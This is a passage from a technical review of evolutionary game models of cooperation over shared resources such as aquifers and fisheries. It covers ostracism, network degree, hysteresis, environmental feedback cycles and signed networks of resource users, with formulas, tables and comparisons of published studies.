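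In the donation game, clusters protect cooperators because cooperators help each other. In the ostracism model, cooperators gain nothing from cooperating neighbours, so clustering doesn't help them. It does help defectors, who don't ostracise each other. Clusters of either kind form more easily when individuals have few ties, so having few ties helps cooperators in the donation game and defectors in the ostracism model.

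More ties help because they leave fewer defectors in neighbourhoods that tolerate them. Ostracism in the model depends on the fraction of a player's contacts who cooperate, not the number, so a defector whose only contact cooperates faces as much of it as one whose 99 contacts all cooperate.

### Communities within the network

Chung, Chew and Lai (2014), in *Influence of community structure on cooperative dynamics in coupled socio-ecological systems*, found that whether dividing a population into groups harms cooperation depends on how sharp the division is. They simulated 200 players with an average of 99 ties each, started with 80 per cent cooperators, and rewired ties so that more of them ran within two equal groups. In each round, players compared their earnings with those of a random contact and sometimes copied a contact who earned more.

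In a network without groups, cooperation prevailed until defectors put in about 2.5 times a cooperator's effort. That threshold fell to 2.3 times when 60 per cent of ties ran within groups and to 2.2 times at 70 per cent. But when at least 85 per cent of ties ran within groups, there were more cooperators than in the undivided network when defectors put in at least 2.4 times a cooperator's effort.

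Chung and colleagues attribute the decline to defectors clustering together, which is easier when groups are weak. In strongly divided networks, each group is close to a small population in which everyone knows everyone else. At 95 per cent, a player has ties to about 94 of the 99 others in the group, so a defector can't easily escape sanctions. Chung and colleagues found the same pattern with four groups, and with six groups of unequal size in a scale-free network.

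Ringsmuth, Lade and Schlüter (2019), in *Cross-scale cooperation enables sustainable use of a common-pool resource*, modelled two communities, each with its own reservoir, cooperators and defectors. When water flow was the only link between them, a high level of cooperation in one community could make cooperation collapse in the other, because the extra water made defecting more profitable there. Even weak social ties could prevent this, because cooperators in one community then also ostracised defectors in the other.

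A calculation with their formula suggests that weak ties can raise the maximum strength of ostracism by 20 per cent if ostracism from outside counts a fifth as much as ostracism from inside. If no water passes between the reservoirs, two fully cooperating communities can then resist defectors who put in 2.4 times as much effort, instead of twice as much.

### Abrupt collapse and hysteresis

In the ostracism model, a small change can have a large and lasting effect. Tavoni and colleagues varied $t$, which sets how many cooperators ostracism needs to be effective. Changing $t$ from −160 to −165 shifts the ostracism curve by only 0.3 percentage points. But when defectors put in about 3.1 to 3.7 times as much effort as cooperators, this shift removes the state in which the two coexist, leaving only universal defection.

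At 3.4 times the effort, for example, about two-thirds of farmers cooperate before the change and the stock is around 53. After it, nobody cooperates and the stock falls to 30. Changing $t$ back to −160 doesn't restore cooperation, because a few cooperators in a population of defectors can't ostracise anyone effectively. For cooperation to recover, nearly two-thirds of the farmers would have to start cooperating at the same time.

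This is an example of hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Such a system collapses at one threshold and recovers only at another, so restoring the conditions from just before the collapse is not enough to reverse it. The reservoir has only one stable level for a given total effort, so the abrupt change comes from the link between the water and the farmers' behaviour. Lade, Tavoni and colleagues (2013) make the more general point, in *Regime shifts in a social-ecological system*, that connecting people to a resource can produce sudden shifts even if neither would have them alone.

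Sugiarto, Chung and colleagues (2015) warn in *Socioecological regime shifts in the setting of complex social interactions* that regime shifts can destroy both cooperation and the resource. Sugiarto's doctoral thesis, *Investigation on regime shifts in coupled socio-ecological system* (2017), used simulations and approximate calculations to study how these shifts depend on the network. Whether hysteresis occurred depended on the average degree. More ties delayed the critical transition by making the population slower to change.

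This resistance to change can protect a shared resource while most people cooperate, but it can also make the resource harder to restore after a collapse. In a well-connected population of defectors, a few new cooperators are a small part of everyone's contacts. In a sparse network, three cooperators could be three of a defector's four contacts, which could make defecting unprofitable there.

Sugiarto also found that hysteresis was strongly associated with scale-free structure and with division into communities. The communities produced additional stable states between full cooperation and full defection, in which some communities defected and benefited from the restraint of others. These states resembled data from Bali's subaks, traditional associations of rice farmers who share irrigation water.

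The evidence on hubs is weaker. Chung and colleagues reported in 2014 that cooperation survived better on scale-free networks than on random ones. The networks had almost the same average degree (50 and 49), but the scale-free network had 500 players and the random one had 200, so hubs may not explain the difference in cooperation.

In the ostracism model, a hub earns no more than anyone else who uses the same strategy, because a farmer's harvest doesn't depend on the number of contacts. So if hubs do help, it can't be because they accumulate payoffs over many ties, as they do in two-player games. But a hub is a contact of many players. A cooperating hub raises the level of ostracism for every defector connected to it, and a hub that switches to defection lowers it for all of them. Hubs could therefore strengthen both cooperation and defection, which would be consistent with the link between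 scale-free networks and hysteresis.

### Farmers above a Spanish aquifer

Marco and Goetz applied these ideas to the western La Mancha aquifer in Spain, where farmers pump groundwater to irrigate their crops, in *Tragedy of the Commons and Evolutionary Games in Social Networks*. They simulated 7,500 farmers on scale-free networks with an average degree of 15. Farmers who comply with the norm plan their water use 25 years ahead, while defectors plan only one year ahead. The model's pumping costs, farm income and water table behaviour come from earlier studies of the region.

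Defectors lose a multiple of the extra profit they make by defecting, so complying pays better when the multiple is above 1. The multiple depends on how many of a farmer's contacts comply, as in Chung and colleagues' model, but it is also larger when those compliers know each other and when water is scarce. Marco and Goetz rewired the network to vary how many of a farmer's contacts knew each other, while keeping the number of ties the same.

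| Compliers at the start | Depth of the water table | What happens to compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 m | Collapses within five years, however close-knit the network |
| 50% | 40 m | Holds or grows if the network is close-knit |
| 65% | 15 m | Mostly declines, but much less in the most close-knit network |
| 65% | 40 m | Grows except in the least close-knit network |

The share of compliers needed at the start for compliance to spread ranged from 40 per cent under the best conditions to 96 per cent under the worst. Average degree was the same throughout, so it alone can't predict whether this will happen. Marco and Goetz also found that adding ties helps only up to a point. If 60 per cent of a farmer's contacts comply, at most about 36 per cent of all possible ties among those contacts can join two compliers. Once all of those ties exist, further ties add no pressure. For the same average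 degree and share of compliers, large networks did worse than small ones, because a farmer's contacts in a large network are less likely to know each other.

Compliance never became universal, because some defectors had few or no compliers among their contacts. The same isolation protects pockets of defectors in sparse networks. Marco and Goetz suggest that a one-time payment to defectors who switch could overcome it. With the water table at 15 metres, defecting earns about €316 more per hectare than complying. A defector who plans only one year ahead would switch if the payment covered the part of this gain that social pressure doesn't already remove. If enough farmers switched, social pressure would keep them from going back without further payments.

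Even if everyone complied, this aquifer would run out, because the agreed limit allows more pumping than rain can replace. Starting full, it would last 135 years with full compliance and 106 years if everyone defected. A high fraction of cooperators protects a resource only if the norm they follow is strict enough.

The study can't show how hubs affect the outcome because all its networks were scale-free. Its account of social pressure is also much less certain than its farm economics. Marco and Goetz acknowledge that neither the literature nor earlier experiments support their specific formula. The thresholds of 40 and 96 per cent therefore illustrate how widely the requirement can vary and are not estimates for La Mancha.

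### When sanctions cost something

In all these models, cooperators always punish defectors and lose nothing by doing so. Marco and Goetz explicitly assume that farmers know at once what all their contacts are doing and that they retaliate immediately, at no loss to themselves. Tavoni and colleagues have some justification for this, since an owner loses little by refusing to lend a tractor. But the owner may miss out on a favour in return, and somebody has to find out how much water a neighbour pumped at night.

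Sasaki and Uchida (2012) note that in most models of sanctions, punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. Players who cooperate but leave the punishing to others therefore earn more than those who punish. If players copy those who earn more, punishment becomes rare and defectors can return.

The cost of refusing to help defectors could also undo the advantage of having many ties. In the earlier example with 70 per cent cooperators, a cooperator with four contacts has about one defector among them, while a cooperator with 99 has about 30. In the well-connected population, cooperators earn 111 and defectors 102. If each refusal cost a cooperator 0.4, less than half a per cent of income, 30 refusals would cost 12 and more than cancel the cooperators' lead of 9. Having more ties would then hurt cooperators, as it does in the donation game, where they pay for every neighbour they help.

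Not every form of costly enforcement has this effect. *Emergence of cooperation in a coupled socio-ecological system* (Sugiarto, Chung and colleagues, 2017) compared ostracism with voluntary enforcement, in which users police others directly. The two led to similar outcomes when the average degree was high, but when it was low, voluntary enforcement could make the system oscillate without settling down. The benefit of many ties may therefore not depend on ostracism in particular, although this comparison doesn't show what happens if the cost of enforcement rises with every contact a user has to police.

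A community can also pay someone else to enforce its rules. Breen and Tavoni, in *Guards vs Vigilantes*, compared punishment by users with punishment by guards paid through a tax on users. Guards could maintain the norm under a wider range of conditions than users could. They also don't need to be neighbours of the people they punish, so clustering together would protect defectors less.

Research on Spanish groundwater also suggests that pressure from neighbours is rarely enough. López-Gunn's *Groundwater governance and social capital* compares two neighbouring aquifers and concludes that close ties within a group are necessary for collective action but not sufficient. Ties to other groups and to authorities played a decisive role. *The co-evolution of collective groundwater management* (Hoogesteger, Sanchis Ibor and colleagues, 2025) describes organised groundwater users in eastern La Mancha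 who work closely with research institutes and water authorities in a system that includes remote sensing.

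## Payoffs that change with the resource: cycles, collapse and the number of neighbours

In the ostracism model, a fuller reservoir makes defecting more tempting, but a defector always harvests more than a cooperator. In another family of models, the state of the resource determines whether cooperation or defection has the higher payoff. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) began this work by describing an "oscillating tragedy of the commons". Defection has the higher payoff when the resource is rich, so defectors degrade it until it is scarce enough for cooperation to have the higher payoff, and cooperators then restore it.

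### How the cycle works

Let $m$ be the state of the resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (replete). When the resource is replete, two cooperators earn $R$ each and two defectors earn $P$ each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns $T$, and the cooperator earns $S$. Most network studies use a version in which the two strategies swap payoffs when the resource is depleted. For values of $m$ between 0 and 1, payoffs are a weighted average of the two cases.

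With $R = 3$, $S = 0$, $T = 5$, $P = 1$ and half of the players cooperating, cooperators earn 1.5 and defectors 3 when the resource is full. These payoffs swap when it is depleted, and both earn 2.25 halfway between. This swap is a stronger assumption than the harvesting game with high and low rates makes, because in that game the advantage of harvesting at the high rate shrinks as the stock falls but never reverses. For the payoffs to swap, a skipper's extra pots would have to lose money when lobsters are scarce, for example because the bait costs more than the catch is worth.

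The resource changes at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = m(1-m)\,[\theta x - (1-x)]$$

where $x$ is the fraction of cooperators and $\theta$ is how fast cooperators restore the resource relative to how fast defectors degrade it. The resource improves if $x$ is above $1/(1+\theta)$, which we can call the balance share. With $\theta = 2$ it is one third.

With the swapped payoffs and a well-mixed population, the cycle repeats forever. With other payoffs, the swings can widen until the system passes close to each of the four extreme combinations of strategy and resource in turn. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) calls this path a heteroclinic cycle. In a finite population, such wide swings can end by chance when the last cooperator or defector disappears.

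The cycle depends on a delay, because the resource must stay rich for a while after most players have started to defect. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) removes the delay by setting the environment's state equal to the current share of cooperators. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the population then settles at half cooperators from any mixed start. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) likewise finds that the outcome depends on how fast the environment changes compared with strategies. Its environments can also grow or decay on their own, as a fish stock does.

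Outcomes other than cycles are possible. According to *Game theory shows how tragedies of the commons might be averted*, a press release on the original study, Weitz and colleagues found that the tragedy can be avoided only if cooperating earns more than defecting even when the resource is depleted and others keep degrading it. With swapped payoffs, a lone cooperator among defectors on a depleted resource earns $P$ and the defectors earn $S$, so the condition is $P > S$.

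### A limit on the number of neighbours

All of this assumes a well-mixed population. Stella, Baar and Bauso (2022), in *Lower network degrees promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with environmental feedback*, placed the game on regular networks. They first extended the rule $b/c > k$ to any prisoner's dilemma without feedback. Under death–birth updating and weak selection, cooperators persist if the number of neighbours $k$ is below

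$$\frac{R-S+\sqrt{(R-S)^2-4(P-S)(T-R-P+S)}}{2(P-S)}$$

In a donation game this equals $b/c$. With $R = 5$, $S = 0$, $T = 8$ and $P = 1$ it is about 4.6. Half of the players end up cooperating if everyone has 3 neighbours, and cooperators die out if everyone has 9.

They then let the payoffs depend on a resource that the whole population shares. The effect is easiest to see in a donation game. A cooperator pays $c$ when the resource is replete, and a defector bears that cost when it is depleted, so the net cost of cooperating is $c(2m-1)$. Putting this into the rule gives the condition for cooperators to gain ground:

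$$\frac{b}{c} > k\,(2m-1)$$

If $b/c$ exceeds $k$, the condition holds even when the resource is replete, so everyone ends up cooperating and the resource stays replete. Otherwise the resource cycles around the level at which the two sides of the condition are equal, $m = \tfrac{1}{2} + b/(2ck)$, and its average over a full cycle is exactly that level. The table applies this to $b/c = 5$.

| Neighbours per player | Long-run outcome | Average state of the resource |
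|---|---|---|
| 4 | Everyone cooperates | 1 |
| 10 | Cycles | 0.75 |
| 20 | Cycles | 0.63 |
| Very many | Cycles | 0.5 |

Having fewer neighbours therefore improves the resource, but in the cycling cases it does not change the average share of cooperators over a cycle, which stays at the balance share, $1/(1+\theta)$. A study that recorded only the fraction of cooperators would miss the effect of degree above the threshold.

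Other prisoner's dilemma payoffs give similar results. With $R = 3$, $S = 0$, $T = 5$, $P = 1$ and $\theta = 2$, Stella and colleagues found that a network with 3 neighbours per player settles with one third of players cooperating and the resource at 0.91, and reported that cycles return with 9 neighbours. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues corrected the claim about cycles with a complete analysis of the same equations in *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Promote Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* (2024). If $T-R$ is larger than $P-S$, as it is here, the oscillations die out at any degree. If the two differences are equal, as in a donation game, the oscillations last forever. If $T-R$ is smaller, no state is stable once the degree is above the threshold.

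When $T-R$ is larger, the number of neighbours has two thresholds. Below the lower one, everyone cooperates and the resource is replete. Between them, cooperators and defectors coexist on a replete resource. Above the upper one, the resource settles at an intermediate level. Zhang and colleagues' numerical examples showed these outcomes with 3, 4 and 6 neighbours, respectively. Simulated agents that learned by trial and error, without copying anyone, followed the same paths with 3 and 4 neighbours.

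These results are consistent with the finding that clusters give cooperators no advantage if everyone shares their benefits equally, because here all players share only the state of the resource. Each player still earns payoffs from neighbours, and earns $b$ more from a cooperating neighbour than from a defecting one. The models therefore suit skippers who fish the same stock and also help each other, but are less suited to skippers connected only by the stock.

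The threshold also depends on what players know. *Network reciprocity reshaped by environmental knowledge and feedback* derives a version of the rule for an environment that changes at random. These changes can promote or hinder cooperation, depending on whether, and how accurately, players know the current state.

### When the update rule gives clusters no advantage

Under birth–death updating, Zhang and colleagues found cycles at every degree, as one would expect from a rule under which clustering doesn't help cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma. Degree can still matter under this rule in other games. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations*, analysed all four combinations of signs for $T-R$ and $P-S$. On a large regular network with more than 2 neighbours per player, the fraction of cooperators changes at the rate

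$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\,x(1-x)(1-2m)\left[(P-S)(1-x) + (T-R)\,x + \frac{(P-S)+(T-R)}{k-2}\right]$$

while the resource follows the same equation as before. A small $\epsilon$ means that strategies change much faster than the resource.

The first two terms in the square bracket give the payoff gap between the strategies in a well-mixed population. The third, which contains $k-2$, is the whole effect of the network and shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. Rearranging shows that, apart from an overall change of speed, the bracket is the same as if a share $2/k$ of everyone's partners were always half cooperators and half defectors, whatever the mix in the population. That share is one half with 4 neighbours and one fifth with 10.

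If the bracket is positive, cooperation has the higher payoff when the resource is scarce and defection does when it is abundant, as in the oscillating commons. If the bracket is negative, the reverse is true. In some games its sign changes when the share of cooperators crosses $x^*$. These possibilities give four regimes.

| Sign of the bracket | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Positive for every share of cooperators | Cycles from every start |
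| Negative for every share | Full cooperation on a replete resource or full defection on a depleted one, depending on the start |
| Switches at $x^*$ and is positive at the balance share | Cycles from some starts, and a single-strategy outcome from the others |
| Switches at $x^*$ and is negative at the balance share | Two stable outcomes, one of which is a mix of cooperators and defectors |

In a prisoner's dilemma both differences are positive, so the first row applies for any $k$ and the network changes only the speed of the dynamics. In the third row, the single-strategy outcome is full cooperation in some games and full defection in others. In the fourth row, a mix of cooperators and defectors on a replete resource is paired with full defection on a depleted one, or a mix on a depleted resource is paired with full cooperation on a replete one.

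The switching point is

$$x^* = \frac{(k-1)(P-S)+(T-R)}{(k-2)\,[(P-S)-(T-R)]}$$

In a game with $P-S = 1$ and $T-R = -0.5$, when the resource is replete, cooperating gives the higher payoff against a cooperator and defecting gives the higher payoff against a defector. When cooperators restore the resource as fast as defectors degrade it ($\theta = 1$), a population whose initial share of cooperators is above $x^*$ ends up all cooperating, and the resource becomes replete even if it starts nearly empty. If the initial share is below $x^*$, the population cycles forever.

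Swapping the two values and reversing their signs, so that $P-S = -0.5$ and $T-R = 1$, gives a snowdrift game on a replete resource. Starting below $x^*$ now leads to full defection and a depleted resource, and starting above it leads to cycles.

| Neighbours per player | First game: cooperators needed for lasting success | Second game: share below which the resource collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No share is enough | No collapse |
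| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Well mixed | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Having few neighbours favours cycles in both games, which removes chances of permanent success in the first and prevents permanent collapse in the second. This happens because payoffs in sparse networks are closer to what they would be if half of everyone's partners cooperated. At that mix, cooperation has the higher payoff when the resource is scarce and defection has the higher payoff when it is abundant, which drives the cycle in both games.

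### When more neighbours protect the resource

In the regimes with two stable outcomes, Wang and colleagues then followed a million random starting points for each degree to see how many led to a replete resource.

In the regime where one outcome is a mix, whether more neighbours help depends on the ratio $(T-R)/(P-S)$, which is negative. More neighbours helped at ratios of −0.6 and −0.9, and fewer neighbours helped at −1.1 and −1.9. The formula for $x^*$ explains this reversal. At a ratio of −1, the network term is zero and $x^*$ is one half for every degree. At other ratios, having fewer neighbours moves $x^*$ further from one half, upwards if the ratio is between −1 and 0 and downwards if it is below −1. A lower $x^*$ is better for the resource in all of these games, because it either widens the range of starting points that lead to a replete state or narrows the range that leads to a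 depleted one.

For example, with $R = 3$, $S = 1$, $T = 3.6$ and $P = 0$, the ratio is −0.6. The outcome with a replete resource then has 87.5 per cent cooperators on a network with 3 neighbours per player, compared with 62.5 per cent in a well-mixed population. However, fewer starting points lead to that outcome on the network.

In the regime where everybody ends up with the same strategy, $\theta$ matters instead. More neighbours help if cooperators restore the resource much faster than defectors degrade it, and fewer neighbours help if they restore it more slowly. The table gives the lowest initial state of the resource from which it recovers, using Wang and colleagues' payoffs of $R = 5$, $S = 1$, $T = 3$ and $P = 0$, with half of the players cooperating at the start and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

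| $\theta$ | 4 neighbours | Well mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 1/3 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

These payoffs reward cooperation when the resource is abundant, so cooperators spread if the resource is above one half and decline if it is below. The network term speeds up both the spread and the decline. When everyone has few neighbours, strategies change before the resource can, and the outcome depends mainly on whether the resource started above or below one half. In a well-mixed population, strategies change more slowly, so the resource has time to recover if $\theta$ is high or to decline if $\theta$ is low. The difference between the two cases is small here because strategies already change about ten times as fast as the resource.

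So under birth–death updating, neither sparse nor dense networks have a general advantage. The advantage of low degree that Stella and colleagues found comes from death–birth updating, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work. Both analyses also assume weak selection and give every node the same degree, which excludes hubs.

### A separate environment for every tie

Some resources are shared by only two people, such as a mooring that two skippers maintain jointly. Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026), in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, gave each tie its own environment, either rich or depleted, and let payoffs strongly affect copying. Cooperation is again the better choice in a depleted environment, and defection in a rich one. Ties between two cooperators are the most likely to become rich, and ties between two defectors the most likely to become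 depleted.

In their simulations, a tie between two cooperators is in the rich environment 73 per cent of the time in the long run, compared with 44 per cent for a tie between a cooperator and a defector and 30 per cent for a tie between two defectors. A player's average payoff from a tie is the average of its payoffs in the two environments, weighted by the time the tie spends in each.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
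|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 3.55 | 0.56 |
| Defector earns | 3.44 | 0.60 |

A player does slightly better by matching its opponent, whether that opponent cooperates or defects. In a well-mixed population, cooperators should therefore take over if they start above about 31 per cent and die out if they start below. Simulations of 1,000 players, all connected to each other, agreed with this when the environments changed quickly. They ended in full defection when cooperators started at 20 per cent or less, and in full cooperation when cooperators started at 40 per cent or more. At 30 per cent, individual runs varied widely.

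This tipping point disappeared on sparse networks of 10,000 players. On a random network where each player had 10 neighbours, cooperation rose even if only 1 per cent of players cooperated at the start. With 4 neighbours per player, the population moved towards an intermediate level of cooperation from every starting point.

The payoffs above suggest why. A small group of cooperators among defectors can persist, since a cooperator with two cooperators among its four neighbours earns 2.05 per tie, while a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns 1.31. Defection can also spread from a lone defector among cooperators. The defector earns 3.44 per tie, while each of its four neighbours earns only 2.80 because the defector makes up a quarter of their ties. If everyone is tied to everyone else, one defector barely affects the other players, who still earn 3.54. Having few ties thus helps whichever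 strategy is rare, so neither can easily die out.

The same effect limits oscillations. When the environment changed slowly, the fully connected population swung so far that one strategy disappeared within a single cycle. On the network with 10 neighbours the swings shrank over time, and with 4 neighbours they soon died out, leaving about 57 per cent cooperators. A square grid gave a similar result. When the environment changed faster, however, the sparse networks settled at a lower level of cooperation than a well-mixed population would.

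This finding seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, in whose model few neighbours can favour cycles. The two models differ in the update rule, the strength of selection and the scope of the resource, and nobody has varied these one at a time. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the equations of Wang and colleagues have a single resource for everybody, which can't respond to a local cluster. When each tie has its own environment, a cluster of cooperators soon enriches its own ties, and defectors at its edge benefit before cooperation has spread to the whole population.

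### One shared resource or many local ones

A resource can also belong to a neighbourhood. Szolnoki and Chen (2018), in *Environmental feedback drives cooperation in spatial social dilemmas*, let the payoffs rise with local cooperation. If $n_C$ of the $G$ players in a group made up of a player and their neighbours cooperate, the player's income from each cooperating neighbour is

$$R = 1 + \alpha\,\frac{n_C}{G} \quad\text{or}\quad T = T_0\left(1 + \alpha\,\frac{n_C}{G}\right)$$

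depending on whether the player cooperates or defects. Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the feedback and $T_0$ the temptation to defect without it. A good environment raises both payoffs, so scarcity never rewards cooperation as it does in the oscillating commons.

In a well-mixed population this feedback does not change the outcome, because defectors still earn more in every environment and take over. On networks, it greatly increased cooperation. On a grid where each player has 4 neighbours, a cooperator on a straight edge between cooperators and defectors earns 3 without feedback, and the defector opposite earns $T_0$. With $\alpha = 10$, the cooperator earns 27 and the defector $3T_0$, because the cooperator's own group contains four cooperators and the defector's only one. The ratio of the cooperator's payoff to the defector's rises from $3/T_0$ to $9/T_0$.

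The gain came slowly because lone defectors can persist for a long time. A defector whose four neighbours all cooperate earns $36T_0$, which is more than a neighbouring cooperator's 27 if $T_0$ is above 0.75. A neighbour may copy the defector, but the two defectors then spoil each other's environment and earn only $21T_0$ each. This is less than 27 if $T_0$ is below about 1.29, so one of them is likely to switch back. Lone defectors therefore wander through the network and disappear only when they meet each other. In simulations with a million players, defectors vanished extremely slowly with feedback, whereas without it they died out exponentially fast.

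Szolnoki and Chen found the same benefit on grids, random regular networks and scale-free networks, so it did not require hubs. On scale-free networks, the feedback also raised cooperation when players compared averaged payoffs. But because every network had an average degree of 4, the simulations don't show whether more neighbours would strengthen or weaken the effect.

*Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) models a prisoner's dilemma in which resources vary from place to place and can oscillate. If the resources update fast enough, they settle into an equilibrium instead. Betz and colleagues likewise found that the mixed state was stable only if the ties' environments updated often enough, and that stronger selection required more frequent updates. In *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, Lin and Weitz (2019) found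 that spatial interactions can send waves of cooperation through a degraded environment.

A model can also give each community its own resource, an intermediate case between a single shared resource and one per tie. Betz, Fu and Masuda (2024), in *Evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedback in a network with two communities*, gave each of two communities its own environment and added a third for the ties between them. Cooperation could oscillate, rising in one community while it fell in the other. An average over both would then hide much of the change in each.

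Few studies have directly compared shared and local feedback. Zhong, Ding and Chen (2026) did so on spatially embedded networks. Betz and colleagues (2026) report that such comparisons show that both unequal degrees and average degree can alter how strategies and the environment change together. They also report that cooperation is often higher in models with local environments on many kinds of network, with some exceptions, whereas the benefits of network structure under a single shared environment depend on degree, payoffs and how fast the resource recovers. A model with a shared environment is the closer match for a lobster stock that every boat can reach.

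## The transition between depletion and repletion

In the oscillating commons, the resource moves towards full or empty depending on how many players cooperate. A fish stock also grows on its own, so it can settle at a level in between under steady fishing. Saeedian and colleagues simulated a stock of this kind with a network of users. The stock died out when users had few ties and partly survived when they had more. The average degree at which the outcome changes is called the critical average degree.

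### How many cooperators the stock needs

Let $R$ be the size of the stock and $K$ its carrying capacity, the largest stock the environment can support. The stock changes at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = TR\left(1-\frac{R}{K}\right) - R\,[x\,\hat e_C + (1-x)\,\hat e_D]$$

where $T$ is the natural growth rate and $x$ the fraction of cooperators. The whole population would extract at the rate $\hat e_C$ if everyone cooperated and $\hat e_D$ if everyone defected. Saeedian and colleagues set $T$ and $K$ to 1, with $\hat e_C$ below 1 and $\hat e_D$ at least 1. A population of cooperators therefore always leaves some of the stock, and a population of defectors never does.

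If $x$ stays constant, the stock settles at $1 - x\hat e_C - (1-x)\hat e_D$. This is positive only if

$$x > \frac{\hat e_D - 1}{\hat e_D - \hat e_C}$$

The numerator is the amount by which extraction by defectors exceeds the growth rate. The denominator is how much extraction falls if all of them switch to cooperation.

| $\hat e_C$ | $\hat e_D$ | Cooperators needed | Stock if everyone cooperates |
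|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 90% | 10% of capacity |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 64% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 25% | 30% |

The first row gives the rates from the main runs of Saeedian and colleagues. At those rates, 16 of the 17 skippers at Amble would have to cooperate, because 15 would be only 88 per cent, which is too few.

Even the cooperators in these runs fish hard by the standards of fisheries economics. The standard fishery model, which Li and colleagues describe, uses the same equation with a single value for everyone's fishing effort. In that model, the stock falls linearly as effort rises, and the largest sustainable catch comes from a stock at half its carrying capacity. In the units used here, that catch is 0.25, at an extraction rate of 0.5. A population that extracts at 0.9 puts in almost twice the effort and catches only 0.09. Cooperating in these runs therefore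 means only that a player's behaviour would not wipe out the stock if everyone adopted it.

### Users who respond to scarcity

Saeedian and colleagues assume that scarcity makes users cooperate, and they call this assumption knowledge feedback. They give community-managed fisheries in Japan and territorial fishing rights in Chile as examples, but call the assumption very optimistic.

Users judge the stock by comparing it with the highest level that a population of cooperators could maintain:

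$$R' = \frac{R}{(1-\hat e_C)K}$$

In the simplest version there is no network. At each step, a random player defects with probability $R'$ and cooperates otherwise, whatever they did before. The fraction of cooperators then changes at the rate $1 - R' - x$, so it settles at $1 - R'$. Combining this with the stock equation gives

$$R' = \frac{1-\hat e_C}{1-2\hat e_C+\hat e_D}$$

This is always positive, so the stock never dies out. As it shrinks, more users cooperate until extraction falls below the growth rate.

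With rates of 0.9 and 1.9, $R'$ is 1/11, and 10/11 of the users cooperate, just above the 90 per cent required for the stock to persist. The stock settles at 1/110, or about 0.9 per cent, of its carrying capacity. Saeedian and colleagues still call this state replete, because they use the word for any state in which some of the stock persists.

The stock ends up so low because users regard a tenth of its natural size as full. When it is at 5 per cent of capacity, they see it as half full, and half of them defect. If they compared it with its natural size instead, it would settle at 5 per cent, with 95 per cent of users cooperating. The journal version prints the formula for this second case, $(1-\hat e_C)/(1-\hat e_C+\hat e_D)$, but the preprint's formula satisfies the model's equations.

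Tu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Coevolution of Resource and Strategies in Common-Pool Resource Dilemmas*, derive the second formula for users who react directly to the size of the stock. They compare six rules for changing strategy, all without a network. The three rules in which players compare payoffs can lead to either full cooperation or a depleted stock, depending on the starting point, even when players favour restraint over income.

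In the other three, players react to the stock, and it survives from any start except under one rule, where they react too weakly. According to the stock equation, at rates of 0.9 and 1.9, players can't save the stock if they still defect more than one time in ten when it is almost gone.

### Friendly and hostile ties

Saeedian and colleagues then placed the users on a network in which each tie is either friendly or hostile. They assume that friends want to behave alike and opponents want to behave differently. This gives six types of pair, three stable and three unstable.

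| Pair | Tie | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| a: two cooperators | Hostile | One starts to defect, or they make peace |
| b: two cooperators | Friendly | Stable |
| c: two defectors | Hostile | One starts to cooperate, or they make peace |
| d: two defectors | Friendly | Stable |
| e: one of each | Friendly | The cooperator defects, the defector cooperates, or they fall out |
| f: one of each | Hostile | Stable |

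One passage of the paper labels the stable and unstable pairs the other way round, but its rules and equations agree with the table.

At each step, the simulation picks a random tie and leaves it alone if the pair is stable. If the pair is unstable, the outcome depends on the state of the resource. In a hostile pair of cooperators, one defects with probability $R'$, and otherwise the two become friendly. Two hostile defectors become friendly with probability $R'$, and otherwise one starts to cooperate. In a friendly mixed pair, the cooperator defects with probability $R'$. Otherwise, either the defector starts to cooperate or the two become hostile, with equal probability.

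In a second version of the model, ties never change, so only strategies can. Two cooperators or two defectors with a hostile tie stay as they are if neither switches strategy. When a friendly tie joins a cooperator and a defector, one always adopts the other's strategy.

No player in either version compares earnings or copies a neighbour for earning more. The members of a friendly mixed pair may end up with the same strategy, but the state of the resource determines which of them switches. This removes both the advantage that cooperators gain from clustering in the donation game and the large incomes that let hubs spread cooperation.

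Players therefore react to the resource only through their unstable ties. For example, a skipper has only stable ties if he overfishes, his friends all overfish, and he is on bad terms with everyone else. He keeps overfishing however few lobsters are left.

### Why sparse networks freeze

At the start of the main runs, each tie is friendly or hostile with equal probability, so half of all ties are expected to be unstable, whatever the players do. The chance that a player has no unstable tie is 25 per cent with 2 ties, 6 per cent with 4 and 0.4 per cent with 8. Players with few ties are so much more likely to ignore the resource from the start, unless a neighbour changes first.

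The effects of a switch in strategy matter even more. Suppose a cooperator has friendly ties to three cooperators and one defector. If he starts to defect, his tie to the defector becomes stable, but his ties to the three cooperators become unstable. Switching reverses the stability of all a player's ties, so a player with many ties may stabilize one and destabilize many others. Making a tie friendly or hostile affects only that tie.

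Saeedian, San Miguel and Toral (2019), in *Absorbing phase transition in the coupled dynamics of node and link states*, had studied this process in a model of opinions without a resource. Players settled a fixed share of unstable pairs by switching opinion and the rest by changing the tie. In a large network with average degree $\langle k \rangle$, the population keeps changing if the share settled by switching exceeds

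$$\frac{3}{2(\langle k \rangle - 1)}$$

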